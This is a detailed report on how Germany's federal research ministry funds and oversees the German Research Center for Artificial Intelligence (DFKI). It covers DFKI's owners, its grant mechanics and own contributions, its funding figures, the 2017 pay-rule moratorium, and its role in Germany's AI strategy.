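# The German research ministry and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI): funding, oversight and policy

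## What DFKI is, who owns and leads it, and how its grants work

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, DFKI) is a non-profit research company with its registered office in Kaiserslautern, in south-west Germany. It dates from 1988 and works mainly on applied AI, in fields such as robotics, language technology, computer vision and factory automation. Most of its money comes from public grants, and Germany's federal research ministry is the largest funder.

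The research ministry was called the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) until 2025. The federal government that took office that May renamed it the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR), moved most of its education policy to the family ministry and gave it space policy, which had belonged to the economics ministry. The ministry kept responsibility for research funding, including DFKI's grants.

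DFKI's *Company Profile* lists research facilities in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Darmstadt and Lower Saxony (Oldenburg and Osnabrück), laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck, and a branch office in Trier. About 960 researchers and administrators work on more than 560 projects, along with 600 graduate students. In 2018 the company had 620 professional staff and 460 graduate students (DFKI 2019), so its total headcount has grown by about half since.

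In DFKI's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), the audited accounts for 2021, the managing directors describe the company's task as linking university research with market-oriented business. Firms bring the research questions behind their present and future products, and DFKI transfers its own and the universities' results to industry. Some of this transfer happens when researchers change jobs. DFKI wants them to move on after a period of training to management posts in industry, university chairs or start-ups, and more than 160 of its staff have become professors.

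### Owners and supervisory board

DFKI calls itself a public-private partnership. It is a limited company in which private firms hold most of the shares and public funders pay for most of the work. The state was involved by contract from the start. On 4 July 1988, the federal government, the states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland, and the company signed a framework agreement for the research.

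The share capital is 2.08 million euros, split into 40 shares of 52,000 euros. At the end of 2021, 33 shareholders held one share each, or 2.5 per cent of the capital, and DFKI held the other seven itself, aiming to pass them on to suitable companies. The owners included SAP, Google, Microsoft, Bosch, BMW, Volkswagen, Airbus, Intel and the retail group behind Lidl. DFKI counted three of the 33 as public bodies, evidently the universities of Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Saarland. It put the public share at 9.1 per cent, which is the proportion of shareholders that were public. These three held only 7.5 per cent of the capital, because the total includes the shares DFKI kept.

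Neither the federal government nor any of the states was on the list, so the research ministry owned no part of DFKI at the end of 2021.

That very probably still holds. DFKI's latest balance sheet, the *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, again shows seven shares held by the company itself and 33 held by others, up from 32 a year earlier. It doesn't name the owners, but most can be inferred from the supervisory board. Under the articles of association, as they stood in 2021, board members come from the shareholders, and the federal government and the states where DFKI has sites may also send members. DFKI currently lists 38 board members. Six come from governments: one from the research ministry and one each from Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Hesse. The other 32 should represent owners: 27 companies, four universities and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German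 applied research organisation. Deutsche Börse, the stock exchange operator, was an owner in 2021 but chose not to fill its seat. If it still owns its share, the count comes to 33, matching the balance sheet.

On this reading, the changes since 2021 are small. The engineering group Bilfinger gave notice on its share in December 2021, and the Technical University of Darmstadt has joined, which would make four public owners out of 33.

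Shareholders get a seat on the board and a close view of the research, but no dividend, since DFKI is a non-profit. The owners voted to put the whole balance-sheet profit for 2021 into reserves. According to DFKI's *AI for the Cloud* (2024), which announced four more projects funded by Google, the company bought its share in 2015, has had a board seat since, and regularly gives DFKI research and development contracts. DFKI was free to spend the money for the four projects as it saw fit, and the results were to appear as scientific papers. DFKI has to spread the results of publicly funded projects without favouring anyone, so owning a share should not give privileged access to them. It is harder to tell whether a board seat gives an owner an advantage anyway.

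### A supervisor without shares

The ministry owns no share of DFKI but is its largest funder, paying about 25.5 million euros in 2025. DFKI also treats the ministry as its supervisor. In *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the Lobbyregister, the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government, DFKI writes that it regularly reports on scientific and organisational developments to the ministry "als aufsichtführende Einrichtung der Bundesregierung" (as the federal body that exercises oversight).

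The ministry has only one of the 38 seats on the board, currently held by Alexandra-Gwyn Paetz. The owners approve the accounts, decide what happens to the profit and formally discharge the managing directors of responsibility for the year. The ministry owns no share, so it has no vote on these matters. It has not led the board recently either. The last three chairs came from companies (the utility VSE, Deutsche Telekom and, since November 2025, the laboratory supplier Sartorius), and their deputies came from state governments. The current chair is Oscar-Werner Reif of Sartorius and the deputy is Lutz Rumkorf of the science ministry of Rhineland-Palatinate, both elected for three years (DFKI, 2025).

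A 2021 compliance case shows how DFKI's board and shareholders deal with problems inside the company. Internal auditors had investigated irregularities around building work and identified a case in a former commercial managing director's area of responsibility. The board set up a committee of inquiry, and its first three members came from Deutsche Telekom, the speech-software firm Cerence and Google. In December 2021 the shareholders resolved to pursue civil claims against the former director. The ministry had no part in the committee, although public money was at stake. DFKI conceded that it might have to repay a substantial amount of past grants, but it rated the probability as very low and set no money aside.

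The ministry's power over DFKI comes mainly from its grants. It sets the conditions, can audit compliance, and can stop approving new projects, as it did for a time after a critical 2017 federal audit report on pay. A scientific advisory board of outside experts reviews the publicly funded projects twice a year.

DFKI also influences funding policy. Its managing directors write in the 2021 accounts that DFKI seeks an active part in defining funding programmes, and that its experts work on the development of German and European funding law. DFKI therefore advises on programmes from which it later hopes to receive money. This is not improper in itself, and DFKI discloses it. The effort it declared for 2025 was also very small, at between 10,001 and 20,000 euros and a tenth of one full-time post. But the ministry and DFKI have been talking to each other for almost four decades, which matters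 more and which these figures can hardly measure.

### The people who run it

Much of that conversation went through Wolfgang Wahlster, a computer scientist who spent 30 years at DFKI and chaired its management for many of them. After stepping down he took the title of Chief Executive Advisor, and in June 2026 the Lobbyregister still listed him among the seven people who represent DFKI's interests to parliament and government. DFKI's 2019 *Company Profile* lists Jana Koehler as chief executive, but she held the post only briefly. Antonio Krüger took over on 7 November 2019 and has led the company since, as scientific and technical managing director and chair of the management. Helmut Ditzer became commercial managing director on 1 May 2021. He oversees finance and grant administration, so he deals with most of what is described below.

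Both were still in office in mid-2026. The register entry of 17 June lists them as the two managing directors, and *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*, the August 2026 issue of DFKI's magazine, identifies Krüger as chief executive.

### From the call to the last payment

A project grant is public money for one research project with a fixed term and budget. It starts with a call, in which the ministry announces that it will fund work on some topic. DFKI applies, either alone or in a consortium with universities and firms. In 2021 it led the consortium in 14 of its projects, which made it responsible for each project's success and sometimes for handling the partners' money. The research ministry currently funds ActGPT, for example, a project in which DFKI's robotics centre in Bremen is trying to turn instructions in ordinary language into movements that a robot can carry out.

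If the ministry approves, it issues an award for that project only. In the Lobbyregister, DFKI describes its income from the ministry as single grants based on single applications, under standard conditions such as NKBF 98 and NKBF 2017. These are the 1998 and 2017 versions of the ministry's general terms for research grants on a cost basis, which were written for commercial companies. On a cost basis, the project's bill may include a share of overheads and the wear on equipment, as well as salaries and purchases.

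Once the work begins, DFKI pays for it first and is reimbursed after submitting a quarterly statement of its costs. This takes a fair amount of cash. In 2021 DFKI had on average 18.1 million euros of liquid funds, of which 5.8 million belonged to project partners. The remaining 12.4 million or so would have covered about two months of its costs, which were 5.8 million euros a month. Its reserves seem smaller now. At the end of 2025 it had 6.4 million euros in the bank, less than one month's costs, though the balance on a single day can mislead. On the same day it had 129.1 million euros of unfinished project work on its books, for which funders and clients had paid 109.4 million. The difference, close to 20 million euros, is a rough measure of how much work DFKI was financing until others paid for it.

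DFKI's own contribution is the part of a project's costs that the grant does not cover. Its size depends on the funding rate, which differs between programmes. According to the 2021 accounts, DFKI's non-profit sphere, which carries the grant-funded projects, had costs of about 63 million euros that year, and DFKI put own contributions of 8.8 million euros into public projects. That is roughly 14 per cent, so the funders covered an estimated 85 per cent on average. This average combines funding from the federal government, the states and the European Union, and the rate in any one grant from the research ministry may be well above or below it.

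Take, as an illustration, a two-year project that costs 1 million euros in equal quarters, with a funding rate of 85 per cent:

- Each quarter DFKI spends 125,000 euros and then sends in its statement.
- The ministry pays back 106,250 euros, and 18,750 euros stays with DFKI.
- After eight quarters DFKI has received 850,000 euros and has paid 150,000 euros itself.

A million-euro project therefore leaves DFKI 150,000 euros short, even if everything goes to plan.

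### Where the own contribution comes from

DFKI cannot cover that gap with other grants, because each pays for its own project and usually leaves a gap too. It needs money that isn't tied to a project. Most of this comes from contract work, where the price can include a margin.

The 2021 accounts show the mechanism because German tax law requires DFKI to keep separate books for its different kinds of activity. Grant-funded work ran a deficit of 2.4 million euros. Contract research for industrial clients, shareholders and the EU made a surplus of 3.1 million, commercial services made 0.5 million, and rents and other assets made another 0.5 million. The company therefore had an overall surplus of 1.6 million euros. Contract research and commercial services had a combined output of 10.9 million euros, about a third of which was surplus. At that margin, DFKI would need about 460,000 euros of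 contract work to pay its part of the million-euro project above.

The other source is reserves, meaning surpluses from earlier years. In its 2021 accounts, DFKI took 8.8 million euros for own contributions out of its operating reserve and put an equal amount into a new reserve for own contributions and investments. Its equity rose by 1.6 million euros over the year, so DFKI did not deplete its savings.

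Success with grants makes the problem bigger, because more projects require more own contributions and contract income does not automatically grow with them. In 2021, money from industry fell by 15.5 per cent to 7.5 million euros, or 9.9 per cent of the order volume (the parts of all projects and contracts that fall in the year), while public funding rose. DFKI blamed the pandemic and listed the decline among its financial risks because it makes partly funded projects harder to co-finance. It also complained that unsatisfactory terms in individual programmes limited what it could do in strategically relevant fields, naming one programme from the economics ministry and one from the labour ministry.

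DFKI has had little surplus to save since. It made a loss of about 331,000 euros in 2024 and a profit of about 48,000 euros in 2025, on a total output (revenue adjusted for the change in unfinished projects) of 93.8 million euros.

### What institutional funding would change

Other German research organisations receive institutional funding, a standing public contribution to their general budget that they can spend on permanent staff, buildings, new ideas without a sponsor, or their share of a partly funded project. The Helmholtz Association, which runs the big national research centres, gets roughly two thirds of its budget this way. Fraunhofer, whose work is closer to DFKI's, gets about a third and has to earn the rest from contracts and project grants. In both cases the federal government pays about nine tenths of the institutional funding and the states pay the rest.

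DFKI belongs to none of these national organisations, although Fraunhofer is one of its owners, and it states in the Lobbyregister that it has no institutional base funding. When DFKI fails to win a call, it has to find other money for the salaries the project would have covered, whereas a Fraunhofer institute still has its base funding. No ministry approves DFKI's general budget, which gives it freedom, but that freedom depends on a constant supply of successful applications.

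The states where DFKI has sites now each pay it between 1.7 and 5.4 million euros a year for AI research at those sites, a much broader purpose than a single robot or language model. In the 2021 agreement, the research ministry and seven states together offered up to 22 million euros a year, provided that DFKI passes regular evaluations. But the register lists even the states' money as grants on project applications, and DFKI still has to apply for it.

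## How much the ministry pays, and the halt in grants over pay

The research ministry paid DFKI about 28.7 million euros in 2023, 26.8 million in 2024 and 25.5 million in 2025. It was DFKI's largest public funder in all three years. DFKI declares its public grants by funder in the Lobbyregister, in bands of 10,000 euros.

Public grants to DFKI, in millions of euros:

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
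|---|---|---|---|
| Research ministry | 28.7 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Economics ministry | 19.0 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Other federal ministries | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Six states | 11.0 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| European Commission | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Other public bodies | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| All public grants | 78.6 | 73.5 | 71.0 |

The amounts are the midpoints of the bands, so the columns don't add up exactly. The states are Bremen, Hesse, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein. Berlin, where DFKI has a laboratory, is not listed in any of the three years. The other public bodies include the German Research Foundation (DFG), which mainly funds university research, and the federal disaster relief agency.

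### The ministry's share

The ministry's grants equalled about 28 per cent of DFKI's total output in 2024 (26.8 of 96.2 million euros) and 27 per cent in 2025 (25.5 of 93.8 million). This is the best available measure of how much of the company's work the ministry pays for, but it is approximate because a payment and the work it covers can fall in different years.

Revenue would be a worse measure for calculating the ministry's share, because it includes the full value of projects completed that year, even where most of the work was done earlier. Measured against revenue, the share would be only 21 per cent. DFKI's reported revenue rose from 88.2 million euros in 2024 to 119.6 million in 2025, but the stock of unfinished projects fell by 25.8 million euros in 2025. After subtracting that, total output was 2.5 per cent lower than in 2024. Staff costs, by far the largest expense, also fell,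 from 75.5 to 72.1 million euros.

The research ministry's share of federal ministries' combined grants to DFKI rose from 52 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2024 and 59 per cent in 2025, although its own payments fell by 11 per cent over the period. Its share rose because the economics ministry's grants fell by more than half. If the economics ministry had still paid 19 million euros in 2025, the research ministry's share would have dropped to 48 per cent. The remaining ministries paid slightly more than before, mainly because the transport ministry increased its grants from 0.6 to 3.7 million euros.

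The research ministry's share of DFKI's public grants hardly changed, from 37 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent in 2024 and 2025. The states made up for more than half of the federal decline. Most of their increase in 2025 came from Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland, DFKI's two founding states. Each paid about 1.2 million euros in 2024, according to the Lobbyregister, and more than 3 million in 2025.

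Public grants made up about three quarters of DFKI's total output in 2025. The remaining 23 million euros or so came from contract work, rents and other sources, which the 2025 accounts don't break down. Contract research and commercial services accounted for only 10.9 million euros of output in 2021, so DFKI may have found more paying clients since then, though timing could explain part of the difference. Gifts from companies came to only about 355,000 euros in 2025, nearly all of it from Intel.

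DFKI has not explained in the Lobbyregister why its federal grants have fallen since 2023. Some of the decline may be due to large projects ending at the same time. The federal budget probably played a part too. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down 60 billion euros of borrowing authority for the climate and transformation fund, from which the economics ministry financed many of its programmes. In 2025 the government had no regular budget until the autumn, and provisional budget rules make it harder to start new projects. Both events are consistent with the decline, but they don't prove why DFKI in particular received less.

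Some of the research ministry's money is more predictable than the rest. Under the 2021 agreement, the ministry is to provide half the funding, up to 11 million euros a year for seven years, according to DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022). If DFKI drew the full amount in 2025, that was 43 per cent of what the ministry paid it that year, and it had to win the rest in ordinary calls.

### Before the decline

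The years before 2022 look different, partly because DFKI measured them differently. Its accounts then split the order volume by type of funder, in millions of euros:

| Source | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal project funding | 33.0 | 38.0 | 48.3 |
| States | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.4 |
| European Union | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 11.6 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Order volume, including other sources | 57.5 | 64.6 | 76.4 |

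Federal money made up 57 per cent of DFKI's order volume in 2019 and 63 per cent in 2021, while industry's share halved from 20.2 to 9.9 per cent. DFKI grew quickly in this period, and public money paid for all of the growth.

The 63 per cent for 2021 covers the whole federal government, while the 27 per cent for 2025 covers only the research ministry, so the difference does not show that the ministry withdrew. For 2021, DFKI gave no separate amount for the research ministry. It reported only the number of projects, with 76 worth more than 500,000 euros from the research ministry and 52 worth more than 200,000 euros from the economics ministry.

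The 2021 percentage is also a share of order volume, while the 2025 percentage is a share of total output. Total output in 2021 was 71.3 million euros, about 5 million less than the order volume, and included 5.3 million that DFKI passed on to partners in EU projects. Federal funding was 68 per cent of total output that year.

The closest equivalent for 2025 is the sum of all federal ministries' grants, 43 million euros, or 46 per cent of total output. The accounting may explain some of the drop from 68 to 46 per cent. But federal funding also fell in euros while total output grew by almost a third, so the federal government very probably pays for a smaller part of DFKI's work than it did in 2021.

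### The moratorium

DFKI's reliance on public grants also restricts what it can pay its staff. The better-pay ban (Besserstellungsverbot) prohibits an organisation that covers most of its spending from public grants from paying its staff better than comparable federal employees. The ban applies to all staff, including those who work on contracts for industry.

DFKI is far above the threshold. It received 71 million euros in public grants in 2025. At that level, it would need at least as much income from other sources, about three times what it has now, to be exempt from the ban.

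On 8 May 2017 the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal court of audit, issued a report on how the research ministry awarded its grants. In response, the ministry imposed a moratorium on funding for DFKI, and the economics ministry followed. Both lifted it provisionally in early 2018, giving DFKI until 30 November 2018 to prove that it complied with the ban. DFKI gives this sequence in its 2021 accounts, where it still described the ban as the main issue affecting its funding.

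The two funders DFKI lost supplied 61 per cent of its public grants in 2023, the first year for which the register gives a breakdown. Their share had fallen to 49 per cent by 2025, so losing both again would do less damage today, though still a great deal.

A halt in new grants reduces funding gradually, because existing projects continue. If a ministry's grants run for three years and start evenly over time, and it approves none for nine months, a quarter of the usual projects will be missing when approvals resume. The gap then closes gradually, starting when the first of the missing projects would have ended. At the research ministry's 2025 level of funding, this would cost DFKI about 6.4 million euros a year at the worst point, the same amount it had in its bank accounts at the end of 2025.

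The moratorium did not visibly reduce DFKI's size. Its staff, counted in full-time posts and excluding student assistants, grew from 482 in 2017 to 510 in 2018 and 575 in 2019. It may have grown more slowly than it would have without the moratorium.

The larger danger was that the ministries would find a breach. DFKI warned that the federal government and the states could then stop funding it and demand back grants they had already paid. Some of the states had also made compliance a condition of their own funding. Because the company had no institutional funding, losing and repaying grants could have forced it to close.

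### Checking every salary

DFKI first had to work out what compliance meant, because neither budget law nor funding law defined in detail how to compare a research company's salaries with the government's. DFKI had its own collective pay agreement, while federal employees are covered by the TVöD, the collective agreement for the public service. The two systems classify jobs differently, so comparing their pay tables was not enough.

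With the consent of both ministries, DFKI set up a project to compare the two systems and then check every employee individually. DFKI and its works council, which represents the staff, built a database in which they recorded and assessed each employment contract and job. DFKI could then compare each person's pay with that of a federal employee in an equivalent position.

Deciding what counts as equivalent is the difficult part. Under the TVöD, a post's duties determine its pay grade, and experience largely determines the step within that grade. Work that requires a master's degree usually starts at grade 13. If an employer overstates a job's duties, the job ends up in a higher grade, and a salary that breaks the ban can seem to comply.

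DFKI submitted its evidence to both ministries by the deadline. The economics ministry accepted the method in February 2019. The research ministry wanted its own audit and set conditions for it, so DFKI brought in outside specialists and described every post according to TVöD rules. The audit began in January 2021. A few weeks earlier, DFKI had employed 676 people, not counting student assistants.

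By April 2022, almost five years after the audit report, the ministry had found that DFKI was complying with the ban, and had thereby accepted the method of comparison. DFKI still had to show which procedures would keep future pay decisions within the limit.

The finding concerned DFKI's pay at the time of the audit. It does not show whether the company had paid too much before 2017, and the 2021 accounts mention no repayment over salaries.

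As a precaution, DFKI did not raise the rates in its pay agreement in 2018 and 2019, and by April 2022 it had still not made up the shortfall in employees' pay. It could not easily do so with a back payment, because the ministries might have counted the money as pay for the year in which staff received it, pushing some employees over the limit.

The rule also applied to the company's two managing directors. The finance ministry can allow exceptions, and it approved one for each of them, at the civil service grades B6 and B3. In a federal ministry, the head of a directorate is typically graded B6 and the head of a unit B3. Krüger had been chief executive for almost six months before the research ministry confirmed the exception for his contract. DFKI complained that the permitted salaries and the slow approvals put off many applicants for senior posts.

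The compliance case over building work was still open in April 2022 and, like the pay issue, could have led to repayments.

### Should the ban apply to DFKI?

One argument for the ban is that when a grant reimburses actual costs, higher salaries raise the project's costs, so the same grant funds less research. Another is that without the ban, DFKI could use federal money to hire people away from state universities, which have to keep to public pay scales. And if a private legal form were enough to avoid those scales, ministries could move work into companies whenever they wanted to pay more.

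The ban also affected the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The Bundesrechnungshof's annual audit findings, *Bemerkungen 2016* (2016), include an entry on DLR, which was to comply with the ban in future.

DFKI objects that it competes for AI specialists with companies that can pay far more, some of which are its own shareholders. In the 2021 accounts it wrote that the ban made it harder to raise salaries and to recruit leading researchers. The difficulty in recruiting leading researchers is easy to believe, but DFKI was evidently able to recruit in general, since its workforce, including student assistants, grew by 21.9 per cent in 2021. DFKI also wants many of its researchers to move to industry after some years, and for them a modest salary is easier to accept. The ban does the most harm among the experienced researchers who lead groups and win the next grants, because DFKI needs them to stay.

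Its better argument is about equal treatment. The Academic Freedom Act (Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetz) of 2012 loosened budget and staffing rules for the large national research organisations, including Fraunhofer and the Helmholtz centres. Among other things, they may pay researchers above the federal scale if the extra money does not come, directly or indirectly, from German public funds. The act did not list DFKI, so a Fraunhofer institute could use industry income to keep a sought-after researcher while DFKI could not, even though Fraunhofer also has institutional funding to fall back on.

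DFKI asked for the same conditions. The Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the state governments, supported bringing DFKI under the act but cannot change federal law on its own. In April 2022 DFKI was still outside the act and reported only early preparations for joining.

There are reasonable grounds for leaving DFKI out of the act, but they mostly concern its budget rules and give little reason to deny DFKI the clause on pay, which concerns only money from outside German public funds. The act was written for organisations with institutional funding, whose overall budgets the government helps to set, and much of it relaxes rules that come with that funding. DFKI has no such budget. The auditors were also watching how the organisations covered by the act used their freedom. The Bundesrechnungshof's *Wirkungen des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes auf die Haushalts- und Wirtschaftsführung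 des Bundes* (2017), dated eleven days after the report that led to the moratorium, examined the conditions for applying the act and the funds that research organisations may manage themselves.

An exemption under that clause would help DFKI keep its best people only if DFKI also earned more from industry. It already needs the surplus from its contract work for its own contributions, and higher salaries would have to come out of the same surplus.

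## DFKI's role in Germany's AI strategy

The federal cabinet adopted its first AI strategy on 15 November 2018, two weeks before DFKI's deadline for proving that it complied with the better-pay ban. The research, economics and labour ministries wrote the strategy, and the government planned to spend about 3 billion euros on it by 2025. The 2021 agreement, DFKI's most predictable source of federal money, resulted from this strategy.

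### What the government planned

The main research plan in the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) was a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs. The government chose a network over a single national centre because Germany's AI researchers and the companies that use AI are spread across the country. Some centres were to develop new methods, while others were to solve problems in particular industries and pass their knowledge on to companies.

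DFKI was to have a "special role" in this network. The government called it the world's largest research institute for AI and pointed to its patents and more than 70 spin-off companies, but gave it no budget and no list of tasks. The government's only concrete promise was to develop the public-private partnership further, make DFKI's structure fit for the future and start negotiations with the shareholders at once. DFKI's ownership seems to have changed little since.

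The government also promised attractive pay at the centres, because companies could often pay much more than public research bodies. It planned a package similar to the Academic Freedom Act, which DFKI was still trying to be covered by in April 2022.

A year later, DFKI was on an equal footing with the university centres. *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019), the federal government's first progress report, lists it alongside centres in Munich, Tübingen, Berlin, Dortmund/Sankt Augustin and Dresden/Leipzig. The government intended to double the funding for all six by 2022. An international scientific advisory board had favourably reviewed the centres' expansion plans.

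In its December 2020 update of the AI strategy, the German government (Bundesregierung, 2020) raised planned AI spending to 5 billion euros. It still counted DFKI among the six existing centres, but promised permanent funding only to the five at universities, provided that they passed a scientific evaluation.

The likely reason is DFKI's legal form. The government wanted a research and teaching network at German universities, and DFKI is a company owned mostly by industry. The federal-state terms for the new funding, published through the science news service idw, define an AI competence centre as an alliance of university departments led by one university. A research institute outside the universities can join such an alliance, but DFKI alone does not meet the definition.

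### Partners and competitors

On 1 July 2022 the five university centres moved from temporary project grants to institutional funding, with up to 100 million euros a year between them, according to TU Dresden's *Eins von fünf* (2022). DFKI's terms under the 2021 agreement are different:

| | Five university centres | DFKI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Institutional funding | Project grants |
| Federal money per year | Up to 50 million euros in total, with a ceiling of 7.5 to 12.5 million per centre | Up to 11 million euros |
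| State money per year | The same amount, from each centre's home state | The same amount, from seven states together |
| Duration | Permanent | Seven years |

DFKI's funding ceiling is similar to the funding of a single university centre. BIFOLD, the Berlin centre, receives 22 million euros a year, the same as DFKI's ceiling. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), by Baden-Württemberg's science ministry (MWK), put the Tübingen centre's funding at almost 20 million. DFKI is a large organisation, however, and 22 million euros was less than a quarter of its total output in 2025.

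The bigger difference is that a university centre can pay for permanent posts from its permanent budget, while DFKI has to keep winning grants.

In its 2021 accounts, DFKI described itself as one of six national competence centres for machine learning, but also listed the ministry's new AI competence centres as competitors. Its auditors noted that it could lose market share to them. Both descriptions are fair, since the centres work together but also compete for the same researchers and many of the same grants. DFKI wrote that it had seen hardly any concrete cases of competition and that the 2021 agreement had reduced the risk to moderate. But it signed those accounts in April 2022, before the permanent funding started, so it could not yet know how that funding would affect recruitment.

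The rivals are also closely connected. DFKI's *Centres of excellence for AI research* lists Fraunhofer, one of DFKI's owners, as the representative of the Lamarr Institute, the centre in Dortmund and Sankt Augustin. Volker Markl, a director of BIFOLD, has also led a research department at DFKI for years. Krüger took over as chair of the centres' joint scientific committee for a year, which, according to DFKI, involved organising an annual meeting of up to 300 of their scientists.

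### The 2021 agreement

In October 2021, ten months after the update, the research ministry and seven states offered DFKI separate support. The states were Berlin, Bremen, Hesse, Lower Saxony, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland and Schleswig-Holstein. The ministry was to pay up to 11 million euros a year, and the states together were to pay the same amount.

The agreement is a declaration of intent, which is weaker than a contract. DFKI wrote in its accounts that the ministry had held out the prospect of the money, on condition of regular positive evaluations.

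The research minister, Anja Karliczek, said that the agreement put DFKI on a solid footing. She then called on the private shareholders to pay more as well. The government had announced negotiations with them three years earlier and was evidently still waiting for a larger contribution. The 2025 accounts don't show whether the shareholders have paid more since.

DFKI announced the 22 million euros as additional money, but state funding hardly grew between 2021 and 2023. An extra 11 million euros from the states would have roughly doubled it. Either the states increased their payments slowly, or they counted some existing grants towards the new total. Berlin signed the declaration but is not among the funders that DFKI declared for 2023 to 2025.

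### The 2022 evaluation

The research ministry appointed an international commission for the first evaluation. DFKI submitted a detailed report in January 2022, and the commission assessed the company, its research departments and its scientific results over the previous seven years. On 18 May it spent a full day at DFKI in Saarbrücken, where more than 100 scientists gave talks, presented posters and demonstrated AI systems. They also explained their research plans for the next seven years.

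DFKI announced the positive outcome on 15 December 2022, along with funding at the agreed level for the next seven years. The agreement had survived a change of federal government since the declaration.

Mario Brandenburg, a parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, said the commission had confirmed DFKI's importance for applied AI research, seen great potential for expansion and recommended 13 specific actions. DFKI was to develop a strategy over the following months and step up its research and the transfer of results to industry. DFKI did not list the recommendations in its announcement, so it is hard to tell whether the commission had found serious weaknesses or only suggested improvements.

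The ministry chose the commission and had already offered the money, so it had an interest in a favorable result. The outside experts had less reason to be generous, and their 13 recommendations suggest that they did more than approve a decision already made. But the announcement quotes only Krüger and Brandenburg, and neither had much reason to dwell on DFKI's problems.

### Project grants without the usual competition

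DFKI says it does not receive institutional funding, although it can expect up to 22 million euros a year for seven years. The distinction is one of legal form. DFKI contrasts the institutional funding of the five university centres with its own 11 million euros from the ministry, which it receives as project funding and must spend on specific projects in application-oriented basic research. DFKI's entry in the Lobbyregister also shows that every grant follows from an application.

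In practice, the money has some of the advantages of institutional funding. DFKI said it would spend the money on research beyond the projects it wins in competitive calls. Its plans included hybrid AI (machine learning combined with rule-based methods), new computing architectures for AI, systems that can work on their own for long periods, and wearable assistants. DFKI can therefore choose some of its long-term topics, within limits the ministry accepts, without competing against other applicants each time.

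DFKI still cannot use the money as freely as a Fraunhofer institute can use its base funding, and it may have to add some of its own. At the average funding rate of about 85 per cent in 2021, DFKI would have to add almost 2 million euros to grants of 11 million. The ministry may apply a higher rate to these projects, in which case DFKI would need to add less.

### Advising the government that funds it

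DFKI has said openly that it wants to help design funding programmes. In the list of business opportunities in its 2021 accounts, it wrote that its researchers' networking strengthens and secures their influence on technology policy, and with it the company's medium-term success. It also wrote that it was working with colleagues from the other national centres on policy proposals for the federal government.

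DFKI researchers have held seats on important advisory bodies. The Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2020, had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Two of the experts came from DFKI: Krüger, who became DFKI's chief executive during that time, and Aljoscha Burchardt, a language technology researcher. The commission presented its recommendations in October 2020. Two months later, the federal government wrote that every part of its updated AI strategy drew on the commission's work.

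The Plattform Lernende Systeme, set up in 2017, is a forum for researchers, companies and civil society. In the 2018 strategy, the government asked it for advice on the kinds of AI research and development that business and society would prefer. Frank Kirchner, who heads DFKI's robotics centre in Bremen, worked in the platform's group on hostile environments, which dealt with robots for places too dangerous for people.

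The same strategy provided for two centres that would test autonomous systems in such places. DFKI is a partner in ROBDEKON, a centre of this kind, which develops robots to clean up contaminated sites with funding from the research ministry. ROBDEKON started a few months before the cabinet adopted the strategy, and DFKI had been building robots for difficult terrain for years, so the partnership doesn't show that Kirchner steered the money to DFKI.

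In 2021 Ina Schieferdecker, who headed the research ministry's department for digitalisation and innovation, held the ministry's seat on DFKI's supervisory board. DFKI also owned the company that ran the Software Campus, a ministry-funded programme that prepares young computer scientists for management posts.

Good practical reasons support these arrangements. Officials need advice from people who know which methods work and what companies can use, and DFKI has both kinds of knowledge. Almost every leading AI researcher in Germany depends on public grants, so excluding grant recipients as advisers would leave few experts to ask. In addition, only two of the inquiry commission's 38 members were DFKI experts.

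The case against giving DFKI researchers advisory seats is that DFKI has a financial interest in the advice. It gains when the government favours applied research with industrial partners, and it treats political influence as a business opportunity in its own accounts. This matters even if the researchers are honest, because people tend to think their own field deserves more money, and an advisory seat lets them say so to the government.

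DFKI seems to have had little influence over decisions about itself. While Krüger and Burchardt were on the inquiry commission, the research ministry was preparing to audit DFKI's salaries, and soon afterwards the government left DFKI out of the permanent funding. DFKI more plausibly influenced research topics. The 2020 update included new funding for trustworthy AI and for methods of testing AI systems, both of which DFKI wanted. But the European Commission was promoting trustworthy AI at the same time, so the government might well have chosen these topics without DFKI's advice. The ministry could reduce concern about such influence by publishing who advised it on each funding programme and which advisers' employers later received grants from it.

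### Working with France

The German government originally wanted to build a public AI centre with France. By July 2018 it was only planning to link existing centres, as members of the Bundestag pointed out in a written question. In its AI strategy that November, the government planned a "virtual centre" with annual calls for joint basic research, staff exchanges, conferences and joint doctorates.

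DFKI built its own partnership with Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, and says the two have had a formal agreement on AI since 2020. In the 2021 accounts, DFKI said it hoped the partnership would become the core of a Franco-German AI institute and improve its chances of a leading role in a large European AI centre.

The research ministry has paid for some of the joint work, including MePheSTO, a project in which DFKI and Inria studied how speech, facial expressions and other behaviour in conversations between doctors and patients could help diagnose psychiatric illness. This is ordinary project funding, far more limited than the shared institute the government first had in mind.

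### DFKI under the High-Tech Agenda

The government that took office in May 2025 set out its research policy in the High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted that July. The agenda's six key technologies include AI. DFKI already had a recognised place in the ministry's AI policy. BMBF's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from before the ministry changed its name, lists DFKI first among the organisations that built up German AI research, ahead of Fraunhofer, the Max Planck Society and Helmholtz.

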